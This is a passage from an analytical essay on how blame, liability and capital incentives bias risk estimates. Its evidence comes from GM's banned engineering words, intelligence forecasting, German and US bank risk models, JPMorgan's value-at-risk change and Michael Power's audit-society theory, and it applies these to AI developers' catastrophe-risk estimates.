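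The experiments also tested only companies that had left out a safety measure. They show how an analysis hurts such a company in a later lawsuit, but not how it affects a company that follows its analysis and adds the measure. But every developer that estimates risks will sometimes decide against a safety measure. In the earlier cyberattack example, the executives would have been right to launch without the new access control if the chance of an attack had been only 0.2%. If the attack then happened, the team's careful memo would be the best evidence against them.

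### The words General Motors told its staff to avoid

On 31 January 2008, GM trained its engineers on the causes of recalls. The slides became public six years later as an exhibit to the *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The settlement concerned an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the engine's power and in some crashes keeping the airbags from deploying.

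One slide lists "judgment words" that engineers should keep out of reports and presentations. Some are lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". The list also includes "Challenger", the space shuttle that NASA lost in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who opposed the launch. Others are words that a safety engineer can hardly work without: "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "serious" and "safety" itself. The next slide lists substitutes, so that a problem becomes an "issue, condition, matter", something defective "does not perform to design", and "safety" becomes "has potential safety implications".

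Part of this is good advice. The slides tell engineers to follow up on any risk they identify until someone resolves it. They also recommend "visible crack 25mm long" over "failed", and contrast "unbelievable engineering screw up" with a report that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. A mechanic can do more with the specific descriptions. But a measurement describes what has already happened. An engineer who followed the rules could record the length of the crack but could not easily write that it would probably kill someone, because the slides also rule out "speculation", and any estimate of future harm is partly speculative.

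GM is fairly open about the motive in its slides. It asks engineers to imagine their words in a major newspaper and warns that readers could take a phrase out of context. Its examples include a Ford engineer's memo and a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against the company at trial. Viscusi argues that decades of lawsuits over risk analyses taught carmakers to stop writing them, and points out that GM's 315-page internal investigation of the switch mentions no safety studies. He concedes that nobody has established the causal link. The slides make it more plausible, because they show that GM used its competitors' courtroom losses to train its engineers.

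GM may also have had a legal reason to ban "defect" and "safety related". A US carmaker must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. An engineer who uses both terms in a memo comes close to starting the five-day period.

The damage the list did is harder to assess. GM estimated in 2007, before this training session, that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not begin the recall until 2014. The list therefore can't explain the original decision. But GM's investigators found the same caution in meetings, where staff described the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. Officials classified the switch as a matter of customer "convenience".

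### Intelligence analysts and percentages

Many intelligence analysts have resisted numbers for as long as their superiors have asked for them, even though they rarely have to worry about juries. Sherman Kent of the CIA campaigned for 14 years for a common vocabulary that tied words such as "probable" to numerical ranges. In 1964 he was still complaining about colleagues he called "poets", who wanted the whole English language at their disposal. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered in the 1970s why his analysts couldn't give percentages like weather forecasters.

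Canadian intelligence analysts explained their reluctance to use numerical probabilities by saying that such uncertain events were hard to quantify and that a number might mislead the reader (Dhami, 2018, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*). A less respectable reason is fear of blame. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, spoke with hundreds of practitioners and concluded that few of them avoid probabilities out of self-interest, and that those who do are mostly at the top of government. Heard (2019), a CIA officer who reviewed *War and Chance* under a pen name, was more suspicious. He wrote that analysts worry that precise numbers make it easier for policymakers to blame them, but "might never say it aloud". If he is right, interviews would understate how often analysts avoid numbers for this reason.

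Tests of accuracy have weakened the respectable reasons for vague wording. In the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, rounding forecasts to a few broad categories made them less accurate. Phrases such as "we assess that" are even vaguer, because they tell the reader little more than that something is likely. Rounding to two categories, likely and unlikely, increased the average error by 31%, and by 15% even for untrained people working alone. Friedman and colleagues also cite a large study of Canadian intelligence reports, which found the forecasts surprisingly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, so these results are weak evidence about risks that unfold over years. But they do show that experienced people's hunches contain more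 information than vague words convey.

Blame can push risk estimates up as well as down. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cites studies in which strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident, meaning closer to even odds than the analysts' record justified. It warns that training analysts to guard only against overconfidence will make this worse. In the model, *k* can be negative. An agency that expects blame for missing an attack gains by overstating the threat, and so does a safety team whose budget grows with the danger it reports. In a company with a product to launch, the pressure is usually to understate the risk.

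Friedman suggests that the conventional fear of being blamed for precise estimates may be "exactly backward", because vague estimates let critics make a judgement look worse than it was. The Bay of Pigs supports this. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of a "fair chance" did not protect them after the invasion failed, and Kennedy complained that they "had just sat there nodding". The general who wrote "fair chance" was still troubled by it 16 years later. Heard, however, summarises the historical evidence as showing that vagueness has drawn blame about as often as precision.

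Most warnings about rare catastrophes are never followed by one, so the penalties people face beforehand matter more than any that come afterwards. In Friedman's experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, explicit probabilities made participants more cautious about risking lives and resources. That caution is a good reason to use numbers, but it may lead a product owner with a launch date to discourage them. Even a leader who asks for numbers may not welcome them. In 2011, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at 30% to 95%, and Obama said the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

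### When hiding a risk costs more than stating it

People can also be punished for concealing a risk, but usually later, if at all. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and an engineer who reports that figure will certainly lose a $20,000 bonus. An engineer who reports 0.2% keeps the bonus and is punished only if the catastrophe happens and an investigator then proves that the engineer knew better. If the chance of proof is 50%, the chance of punishment is 1%. The threat would outweigh the bonus only if the punishment were worse than losing $2 million, and few engineers have that much to lose. If inspectors routinely compared internal notes with the official figure, and caught one false report in five without waiting for a disaster, a punishment equivalent to losing just over $100,000 would be enough.

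A company has more to lose, but the legal penalty for silence may still be too small. GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million for reporting the switch defect late, which was the legal maximum and about a third of what it had expected a recall to cost. *Automotive Fleet*'s "GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight" (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million in 2014, which puts the deaths alone at about $1.1 billion. Lawsuits and recalls added to GM's costs, so silence was probably the more expensive choice, but the people who made it in 2007 could not foresee those costs.

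Liability for hiding a known risk depends on somebody knowing about it. Once crash reports have accumulated in a company's files, a lawyer will probably find them, so speaking up becomes safer. When the only evidence of a risk would be an estimate that nobody has made, the same liability gives the company a reason not to make it. Catastrophic risks from AI are mostly of this kind. The threat of lawsuits should therefore do more to make developers honest about incidents, such as a safeguard that failed last month, than about the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

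Professional reputation best encourages accurate forecasts when they can be checked soon. In the forecasting tournament, the top 2% of participants in one year generally stayed ahead the next, so a good record was evidence of skill. Some organisations use internal forecasting schemes to build such records. An expert on pandemics caused by AI can't build a record this way, because those forecasts can't be checked soon, and has to rely on the respect of colleagues who can follow the reasoning. That respect can be a strong motive in a team that values it, but it won't help much if the same colleagues are waiting to launch.

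Whistleblower protection directly reduces the penalties for stating a risk plainly. The 2014 settlement required GM to enforce its policy against retaliation and to disavow statements like those in its slides, and both duties outlasted the settlement's three-year term. Some recent AI laws also protect whistleblowers. These rules are more useful to an employee who has discovered that the company is hiding something than to an engineer who puts a risk at 2% in a meeting where everyone else says 0.2%. Nobody in that meeting has broken a rule or fired anyone, but the organisers may invite someone more agreeable next time.

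Viscusi proposes a remedy for the legal part of the penalty. Plaintiffs could not use a company's risk analysis against it if the analysis followed the government's method and value of life, unless the company had refused a safety measure that the analysis favoured. This would protect a company that honestly judged a safety measure to cost more than it was worth. The rule would be harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed official method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A developer could win the protection by choosing a low probability, since a lower estimate makes fewer safeguards appear worth their cost.

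Fear of lawsuits has not stopped every developer from publishing risk estimates. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk range for novel weapons that went as high as 1 in 50 per decade, and it continued to sell its models. Publishing the figure makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the company hid the risk, but easier to argue that it knew and went ahead.

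## How a risk number can be lowered without a false statement

An estimator who fears the consequences of a high risk estimate can lower it by changing the analysis. Every estimate rests on choices about what to count and what to assume, and many of these have more than one reasonable answer. The estimator can take the answer that gives the lower number each time and defend every choice. This is safer for the estimator than reporting a lower number than the analysis produced, because a colleague may have seen the original.

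### From 3.2% to 0.1%

Suppose a safety team estimates a 3.2% chance that, within two years of release, criminals will use the company's model in a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The product owner asks whether this is too pessimistic, and the team makes five changes, each of which happens to halve the estimate.

| Change | Defence | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only attacks that cost at least $1 billion | The company's policy is about catastrophes | 1.6% |
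| Count only marginal risk, leaving out attacks that criminals could have managed without AI | The model did not cause those | 0.8% |
| Use a baseline that includes competitors' models | Criminals would have used one of those instead | 0.4% |
| Shorten the period to twelve months | A newer model will have replaced this one by then | 0.2% |
| Treat the two safeguards as independent | Nobody has measured a link between them | 0.1% |

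The last change involves the company's filter and monitor, each of which missed 20% of attacks in tests. The team first guessed that both would miss the same attack 8% of the time, to allow for shared causes of failure. A reviewer points out that the 8% is only a guess, so the team multiplies the two measured rates and gets 4%.

The report now gives a 0.1% chance that, within a year, the model will enable a billion-dollar attack that no other tool would have allowed. The team has made no false statement, but the model is as dangerous as before. There are also good arguments for most of the changes. Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of twelve months, and a company that wants to know what difference its release makes has to look at marginal risk.

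A careful reader can spot a narrower harm, a more favorable baseline or a shorter period, because these change the question, which the report has to state somewhere. The independence assumption changes the answer instead, and it may appear only in an appendix. The problem with all five changes is that the limit stays the same. If executives had agreed, with the original question in mind, not to launch above 1%, any two of the changes would be enough to bring the figure below that limit. Of the 32 ways to accept or reject the five changes, 26 give a figure below 1%.

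Estimators can also report the median of an uncertain estimate instead of the mean. If a team is 90% sure that a risk lies between 0.1% and 10%, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1% but the mean, which is the right figure for calculating expected harm, is about 2.7%. Estimators can put a failure in a milder severity class, as Boeing did with a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A company can also keep the estimate and change the threshold, as some AI developers have done.

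### Gaming, motivated reasoning and selection

A team can arrive at the same five changes in different ways. In deliberate gaming, the team knows that 3.2% is the better answer to the executives' question and looks for changes that will bring the estimate under 1%. In motivated reasoning, the team believes every change is correct. It searches hard for mistakes while the number is high and stops once the number is acceptable, so it finds only the mistakes that made the estimate too high.

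Choosing among analyses can produce a low number even if every analyst is honest and impartial. A company might have five analyses of the same risk, from different teams or different methods, and the one with the lowest estimate survives review because it is the most convenient. If the errors are unbiased on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 45% of the true figure. With twenty analyses, it will be about 27%.

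Penalties for dishonesty may deter gaming, but they don't prevent the bias that comes from selection, and people who have talked themselves into a number don't think the penalties apply to them.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from banks, because reporting higher risk costs large banks money and borrowers' defaults later show how accurate the estimates were.

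A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed, largely from depositors. Shareholders supply the rest, called capital. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. Banks generally prefer to have less, because capital costs them more than deposits do, so regulators set a minimum. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, required banks to have €8 of capital for every €100 they lent to an ordinary company, whether the company was solid or close to bankruptcy. Critics objected that this encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers, who pay more interest.

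Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models instead, once supervisors had approved them. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that probability into a capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, give figures for a typical loan. The bank needs €5.19 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending at a default probability of 0.38%, and €6.09 at 0.54%. A bank that reports 0.38% when the true probability is 0.54% needs 90 cents less capital per €100. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so understating their default probability by a given amount lowers the capital requirement most.

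A bank cannot make most of the changes in the cyberattack example. The regulator has fixed the harm (default) and the period (one year), and nobody subtracts the defaults that would have happened anyway. The bank can still make judgements inside the model, such as which data to use and how much weight to give a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers.

### German banks' predictions and the defaults that followed

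That left room for a large bias. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the German central bank's loan register from 2008 to 2012 to study the 45 banks that had adopted their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so each bank's default estimates already set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others. The banks reported estimates for both groups.

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate does not yet set capital |
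|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations of loans | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average predicted default rate | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults by about a third on loans where the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them on loans where it did not. The gap appeared in every year covered, including the recovery. Those years included a severe recession that any model might have failed to predict, but the recession hit both groups of loans.

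The two groups might have contained different kinds of firms, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. Some firms had borrowed from two banks, one of which had moved the loan to the new system while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but the estimate used to set capital was 22 to 29% lower.

Banks understated default risk most where doing so reduced their required capital most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, and the actual rate was 0.53%. Honest errors would produce part of that ninefold gap, because sorting loans by predicted default rate puts the most over-optimistic predictions in the lowest group. But honest errors would not explain why banks with less spare capital gave lower estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised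 banks did. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The study is less clear about how the bias arose. It was concentrated in new loans. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new system, a change supervisors could easily have noticed. A selection effect called the winner's curse could explain this pattern. If several banks assess a firm and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank gets the business, and only its estimate enters the register. Loan officers may also have stopped recording bad impressions that would have raised the capital charge. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud.

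The researchers think the banks knew, because interest rates were higher on the loans the banks reported as safer, even for the same firm in the same year. The interest rates are less reliable than the default figures, because the researchers had to infer them from firms' accounts and could do so for only 11,759 observations. Loan officers could also adjust a price to new information more freely than they could adjust an approved model. If the interpretation is right, though, the banks had two views of the same risk, and used the more realistic one to set prices while sending the other to the regulator. That would be closer to decay than the bias itself, because the official estimate no longer guided lending.

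### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

In the United States, banks often share one large loan, and each gives supervisors its own estimate of the borrower's default probability. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. They compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

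One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates averaged 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, which outsiders know little about.

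A bank that likes risk might hold little capital and also sincerely see less danger. Plosser and Santos tested this by following each bank over time, and found that the same bank reported lower risk when its capital ratio was lower. They also checked whether weaker banks simply joined the loans they felt optimistic about, but the pattern persisted among banks that had led the deal, which have other reasons to take part. Weaker banks' default estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well than stronger banks' estimates did, much as in Germany.

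This study did not look at defaults, so it cannot show which banks were right. Much of the disagreement may also have been in good faith. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, similarly compared nine large US banks and found wide differences in default estimates, but only a few banks that were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to differences between credit models. Even when every model is built in good faith, a manager who can choose among models that differ by 25% can lower the risk number by picking one with a lower estimate.

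### Trading risk when capital is short

Banks also report how much they might lose by trading. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, but its losses should still exceed that figure on about 1% of days. If they exceed it too often, this suggests that the bank understated its risk.

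Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 bank-quarters. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, and an accurate model should produce 0.63 over about 63 trading days, so the reports looked sound on average. But a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, bringing the total to about three times the average. The comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

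Some banks may have been badly prepared for the 2008 crisis, so that they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues test this explanation using a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Poor modelling is unlikely to explain this jump, because modelling skill would have to drop suddenly between the fourth breach and the fifth.

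The bias varied over time. From 2002 to 2006, the banks had only 0.09 breaches per quarter, a seventh of what accurate models would have produced, so they were overstating their risk in good times. From 2007 to 2009 they had 1.52 per quarter, so they were understating their risk when regulators most needed accurate reports.

Banks could lower their reported risk through ordinary modelling choices. In the simplest models, value at risk is 2.33 times the portfolio's daily volatility, which banks typically estimate from the past one to three years. If volatility was $10 million a day over the last year and $15 million over the last three, the bank can report a value at risk of $23 million or $35 million, depending on which period it uses, and both are standard practice. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected banks' disclosures by hand and found that reported risk varied systematically with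 the length of the data period, the holding period and the simulation method. Banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, the JPMorgan Chase office that invested the bank's spare deposits held an enormous position in credit derivatives, and its value at risk had exceeded the limit. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model, which an internal group had reviewed and approved. The reported risk fell from about $132 million to $66 million. This put the office back within its limit without it having sold any of the position, which later lost about $6.2 billion.

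Staff had a respectable reason for the new model, since they thought the old one overstated the risk, but the new one contained a mistake. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which probably halved the volatility estimate. If the mistake had doubled the risk figure, people would have looked for the cause the same day, but it lowered the figure, as everyone was hoping, and got through review.

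The bank announced its first-quarter results in April with the new figure and did not mention the change. In May it went back to the old model, which roughly doubled the figure for the quarter. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* quotes the bank's defence to the US securities regulator. The bank's finance chief argued that because it had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report, there was "no model change" in the legal sense, and so nothing to disclose earlier.

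By halving the risk figure, the new model removed a reason to stop. It did not create the position, and a daily measure of risk could never have predicted a loss that built up over months. The case is weak evidence of a general tendency, because it is famous for having ended badly and nobody has counted the model changes that halved a risk figure and did no harm.

### Better than a flat rule?

Defenders of internal models can reply that a biased estimate may still be more useful than none. Basel I treated nearly all corporate loans alike, whereas the German models distinguished good borrowers from bad ones. Although their predictions were too low, the models that set capital were even slightly better than the banks' remaining models at separating future defaulters from other borrowers.

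A good ranking is enough for some decisions, such as which of two firms a bank should lend to or which of two weaknesses a safety team should fix first. But the amount of capital a bank needs depends on the level of risk, and so does a decision to launch or hold back an AI model. A regulator couldn't have corrected the German estimates by multiplying them all by the same number, because actual defaults were about nine times the prediction in the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates and 1.2 times in the quarter with the highest. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the reform was good overall, since it also increased lending.

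Regulators kept the internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. The final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, sets a minimum for each default estimate and gives banks less freedom in how they produce it. It also introduces an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Where the standard method requires €8 of capital, the models can save at most €2.20. Also in 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of models that involved more than 200 on-site inspections and about 100 staff. Putting the Basel rules into national law has been slow, and US agencies were still proposing changes to their capital requirements on 19 March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law.

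A floor makes a low estimate less profitable without making it more accurate, and it works even if the regulator can't tell which estimates are too low. However, a bank whose loans really are safe has to hold more capital than it needs. Behn and colleagues expect that models written by regulators would understate risk less, but they doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would still have reason to change their behaviour in ways that make the models less accurate.

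### Why the bias came to light

Even in banking, supervisors were slow to find the problem. They examined models one at a time, and a single model may cover few defaults. For 500 loans, a predicted default rate of 1.76% implies about nine defaults a year, while the true rate of 2.59% implies 13. Even if the prediction were accurate, 13 or more defaults would occur by chance about one year in nine, so the supervisor could not show that the bank's estimate was too low. Across all 237,985 observations, the banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults, but there were almost 6,200, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

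The researchers could detect this because there were many loans, each loan either defaulted within a year or did not, and the same banks made similar estimates that had no effect on their capital. An AI developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe has none of these advantages. There may be only one estimate per model, the catastrophe may never happen, and nobody asks the developer for a second estimate that has no consequences. A bias of a third, which in Germany was worth €34.7 billion, would be undetectable in a range that spans a factor of 400, such as Anthropic's range for novel weapons.

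Plosser and Santos's method is the exception, because it needs no defaults, only several organisations that estimate the same thing separately. Several AI developers or outside groups could do that for a single model, but their estimates would be comparable only if they had first agreed on the harm, the baseline and the period. In the cyberattack example, those choices alone lowered the estimate from 3.2% to 0.2%.

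## Michael Power's account of how managing risk becomes proving that risk is managed

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), has studied since the 1990s what organisations do when outsiders judge them by their procedures. A bank supervisor, for example, can inspect a bank's risk model at any time but has to wait years to find out whether the loans were safe. Power's work is the main theoretical support for the fourth premise in the case for decay, that outsiders reward the document. It also explains how decay could happen among honest people, since nobody in his account has to distort a number.

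Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) described the spread of auditing and performance measurement through the British public sector. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* gives the example of the value-for-money audit, which was meant to find out whether policies worked but in practice drew attention to costs and easily measured outputs. Power later applied the same idea to risk, and his books and lectures together make an argument in four steps.

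1. Outsiders can't observe safety directly, so they ask for evidence of a process.
2. Organisations build the kind of process that produces evidence.
3. Staff protect themselves from blame with caveats and records.
4. Attention moves from the hazard to the record.

### Why outsiders ask about procedures

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required directors to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting and auditors to report on both the assessment and the controls. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, said that auditors had usually preferred to give opinions on managers' processes. It is hard to establish whether a control works, and an auditor who gets it wrong may be sued. Power saw other crises become questions of procedure too. For example, after the British doctor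 Harold Shipman murdered his patients, attention turned to the systems for registering and monitoring doctors.

This step is hard to dispute for rare disasters, but it is weaker where outcomes are frequent and public. For example, patients can compare hospitals' death rates after routine surgery without checking how the surgeons keep records.

The second step has a precedent in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects a rational organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Following them closely might even hinder the work, so organisations separate them from what staff actually do. A hospital can then count the patients it treats without checking how many it cures. Meyer and Rowan found that such organisations rely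 on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

Power describes a society full of inspectors, who ought to notice the gap between managing risk and proving that it is managed. They miss it, he argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), because organisations change themselves to be ready for inspection, and the inspectors then examine control systems and reports produced largely for them.

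### Secondary risk management

An auditor's main job is to manage the risk that a company's accounts contain a serious error. Power calls this the primary risk. The secondary risk is that an error is discovered later and the auditor loses money and reputation. Secondary risk management is the effort to avoid those losses, and Power worries that it displaces the main job.

One of his examples is the reference a university writes for a student. Power thought these had become blander over the years, so employers had begun hiring consultants to investigate applicants. A bland reference can't get its writer into trouble, but employers learn almost nothing from it.

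His other example leads to more paperwork. British law required accountants and lawyers to report suspected money laundering, and in 2004 the press expected a wave of "defensive" reports. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transactions involve laundering. Accountants who rely on their judgement report 60 of these and 198 innocent ones, so 23% of their reports are correct. Accountants who fear punishment for missing a case report 90 of the 100 and 2,970 innocent ones, so only 3% of their reports are correct. If the police have time to read 258 reports and pick them at random, they will find about eight cases of laundering among the defensive reports, compared with 60 among the reports based on judgement.

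Power considers this behaviour completely rational for each professional. No one of them can fix it alone, because the first accountant to stop filing defensive reports would take on more risk of blame, and the police would hardly notice the difference.

Power offers little evidence for this step, and his lecture gives no counts of reports or references. Other people's work provides better evidence, such as Viscusi's mock juries and the words GM told its engineers to avoid. Viscusi's remedy is to protect honest risk analyses from use in lawsuits, but Power expected a change in liability law to make only "a small dent", because defensive habits had become part of how organisations work. The intelligence analysts give Power's view some support, because they resisted percentages even though they didn't face juries.

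The distinction between the two kinds of risk can also disappear. In 1995, Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. It had calculated that this would do the least environmental harm, but protesters boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and it lost money. Power accepts that a company whose main asset is its name may be right to manage its reputation. He is more concerned about individuals who have a lot to lose from being blamed, and about professions that society relies on for frank judgement.

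### The logic of the audit trail

An audit trail is the chain of records that connects a statement in a report to the work behind it. Power argues that people who repeatedly produce such records come to accept them as the facts about performance, and start producing more of them than anyone requires. He calls this the "logic of the audit trail" and uses it to explain why auditing keeps growing even though the people doing the paperwork complain about it.

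British universities, for instance, have to report the effect of their research outside academia. A department therefore has reason to collect letters from officials as evidence, and perhaps eventually to prefer research that will generate such letters. LSE's page on Power is headed "Impact case study". It lists the parliamentary inquiries to which he gave evidence and notes that one of his publications is on the reading list for a professional risk management exam.

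Power (2009) made his most serious charge after the financial crisis, in *The risk management of nothing*. He criticised enterprise risk management, the practice of identifying and controlling all of an organisation's risks through one system. In passages quoted in Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, he describes rule-based compliance as a lot of work but also "a cognitively comfortable world". Staff can finish a checklist and feel that they have done their duty, whereas imagining what else might go wrong is uncomfortable and never finished. The system also stopped at each organisation's boundaries, so a bank could document its own finances thoroughly while nobody recorded the danger that banks posed to one another by lending among themselves.

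This final step, from producing records to neglecting hazards, is the least well supported. If a company hires extra people to do the paperwork, its engineers may have as much time for hazards as before. Record-keeping reduces attention to hazards only if the same people have to do both, or if executives feel reassured by the records and stop asking questions. Power gives reasons to expect this, but no measurements of how staff spent their time.

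### One number for risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear. In enterprise risk management it works like a thermostat setting. Managers add up the risks and act if the total exceeds the appetite. Regulators have widely endorsed the idea, and Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, think academics have criticised it far too little.

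Power objects that an organisation doesn't have a single risk appetite. Suppose a chemical company's board accepts a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $50 million. The sales department, which earns bonuses for growth, treats the 1% as an allowance to use up, while the auditors treat it as a limit to stay well below. Nobody has asked the people who live next to the plant. The single figure shows none of this disagreement. Power would rather have the groups argue until they reach a settlement, a process he calls "risk appetizing".

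Power's view of risk appetite seems to conflict with the advice of Koessler and colleagues that AI developers fix an acceptable level of risk before they see the estimate. The two can be reconciled if people argue about the level first and the board then commits to a number. But Power wants appetite to remain a continuing process, and people who can always reopen the argument can raise the limit whenever an estimate exceeds it.

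### Plans for disasters nobody can handle

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied a more extreme kind of reassuring document. He called it a "fantasy document", meaning a plan to control a disaster that nobody knows how to control. His cases include plans to clean up huge oil spills on open water, to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident, and to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they likened the disaster to something more familiar. For instance, they treated nuclear war as a very large natural disaster.

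A fantasy document can't decay in the sense used here, because it was never based on the knowledge needed to guide action. Executives can make a neglected estimate useful again by tying a decision to it, but tying a decision to a fantasy document would only give guesswork more influence over what they do.

### What Mikes found inside seven banks

Power had also described a cycle in which experts measure something, use the measurements for control, run into a crisis and respond by measuring more. Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School asked whether banks had to follow it. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), she conducted 75 interviews at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and 53 at five others. Fraser Bank and Goethebank had both expanded risk management after heavy losses. She attributes this expansion to the "response imperative", a term from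 Power's *Organized uncertainty* (2007).

Fraser followed this cycle. Its risk officers measured their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered, and extended the models from market losses to loans, tax and computer systems. They combined the results into "economic capital", an estimate of the largest likely loss, and this figure affected managers' pay. When a new method would have assigned more of this capital to the fastest-growing business unit, the unit opposed it for two years and the head of the modelling team left. The bank then adopted a method that raised every unit's figure without singling any out.

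Goethebank's risk officers produced similar figures but treated them only as signs of a trend. The risk committees in its insurance business scheduled 15 to 30 minutes for quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes for issues that nobody could quantify, which members discussed by drawing on their own experience. Regulators were pushing all seven banks towards the same calculations, yet three put judgement and discussion ahead of them. Mikes therefore concluded that the growth of measurement was not inevitable.

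The test for decay is whether an estimate affects any decision, and the two banks differ on it. In 2002, Goethebank's economic capital team noticed that the risk in the insurance business's share portfolio was getting worse, but managers acted only after the losses reached the accounts. The estimate had little influence, even though the risk officers had a great deal. At Fraser, the numbers affected pay and capital, but the risk officers took no part in the main strategic decisions. An organisation can therefore discuss risk seriously while its estimates decay, or use estimates constantly but not for its largest decisions.

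Two of the other banks relied on measurement and lost heavily in the 2008 crisis. Their risk officers pointed out that they had only measured the risks, while the board had made the decisions. One director said that warning the board to change course was "not my job". These responses are close to pure secondary risk management.

At another bank that favoured measurement, though, the chief risk officer received a list every morning of the nine positions most likely to cause a very large loss. The figures had not been through the independent price check that financial reports require, because that check would have taken until after the end of the quarter. "I take the risk that my numbers may be wrong," he said. Although the figures would have failed an audit, they got him into the board's discussions during the crisis.

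Mikes relied mostly on what risk officers said about themselves, and she did not systematically compare the banks' losses. Her study shows that different styles of risk management can survive under the same regulations, but not which style is safer.

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, followed two British banks for five years to see how risk managers got decision-makers to listen. Personal connections helped, as did making tools and adapting them over time. *How experts gain influence*, a version for managers by Mikes, Hall and Millo, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. Their risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank while Anglo's had little visibility outside its specialism. A regulator who looked only at the organisation charts could not have told the two groups apart. This supports Power's claim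 about what outsiders can see, but it also suggests that risk managers' skills affect whether anyone uses their work.

### What records are good for

Many practitioners would reply to Power that an organisation without records forgets its mistakes and can't hold anyone responsible for them. Even Goethebank's sceptics kept a database of losses from failed procedures and systems, and used it to work out what had gone wrong. Researchers could expose the German banks' bias only because the central bank had kept the predictions. Kaplan and Mikes add in *Risk Management* that a good risk function counteracts managers' biases, which lets a company take on riskier projects.

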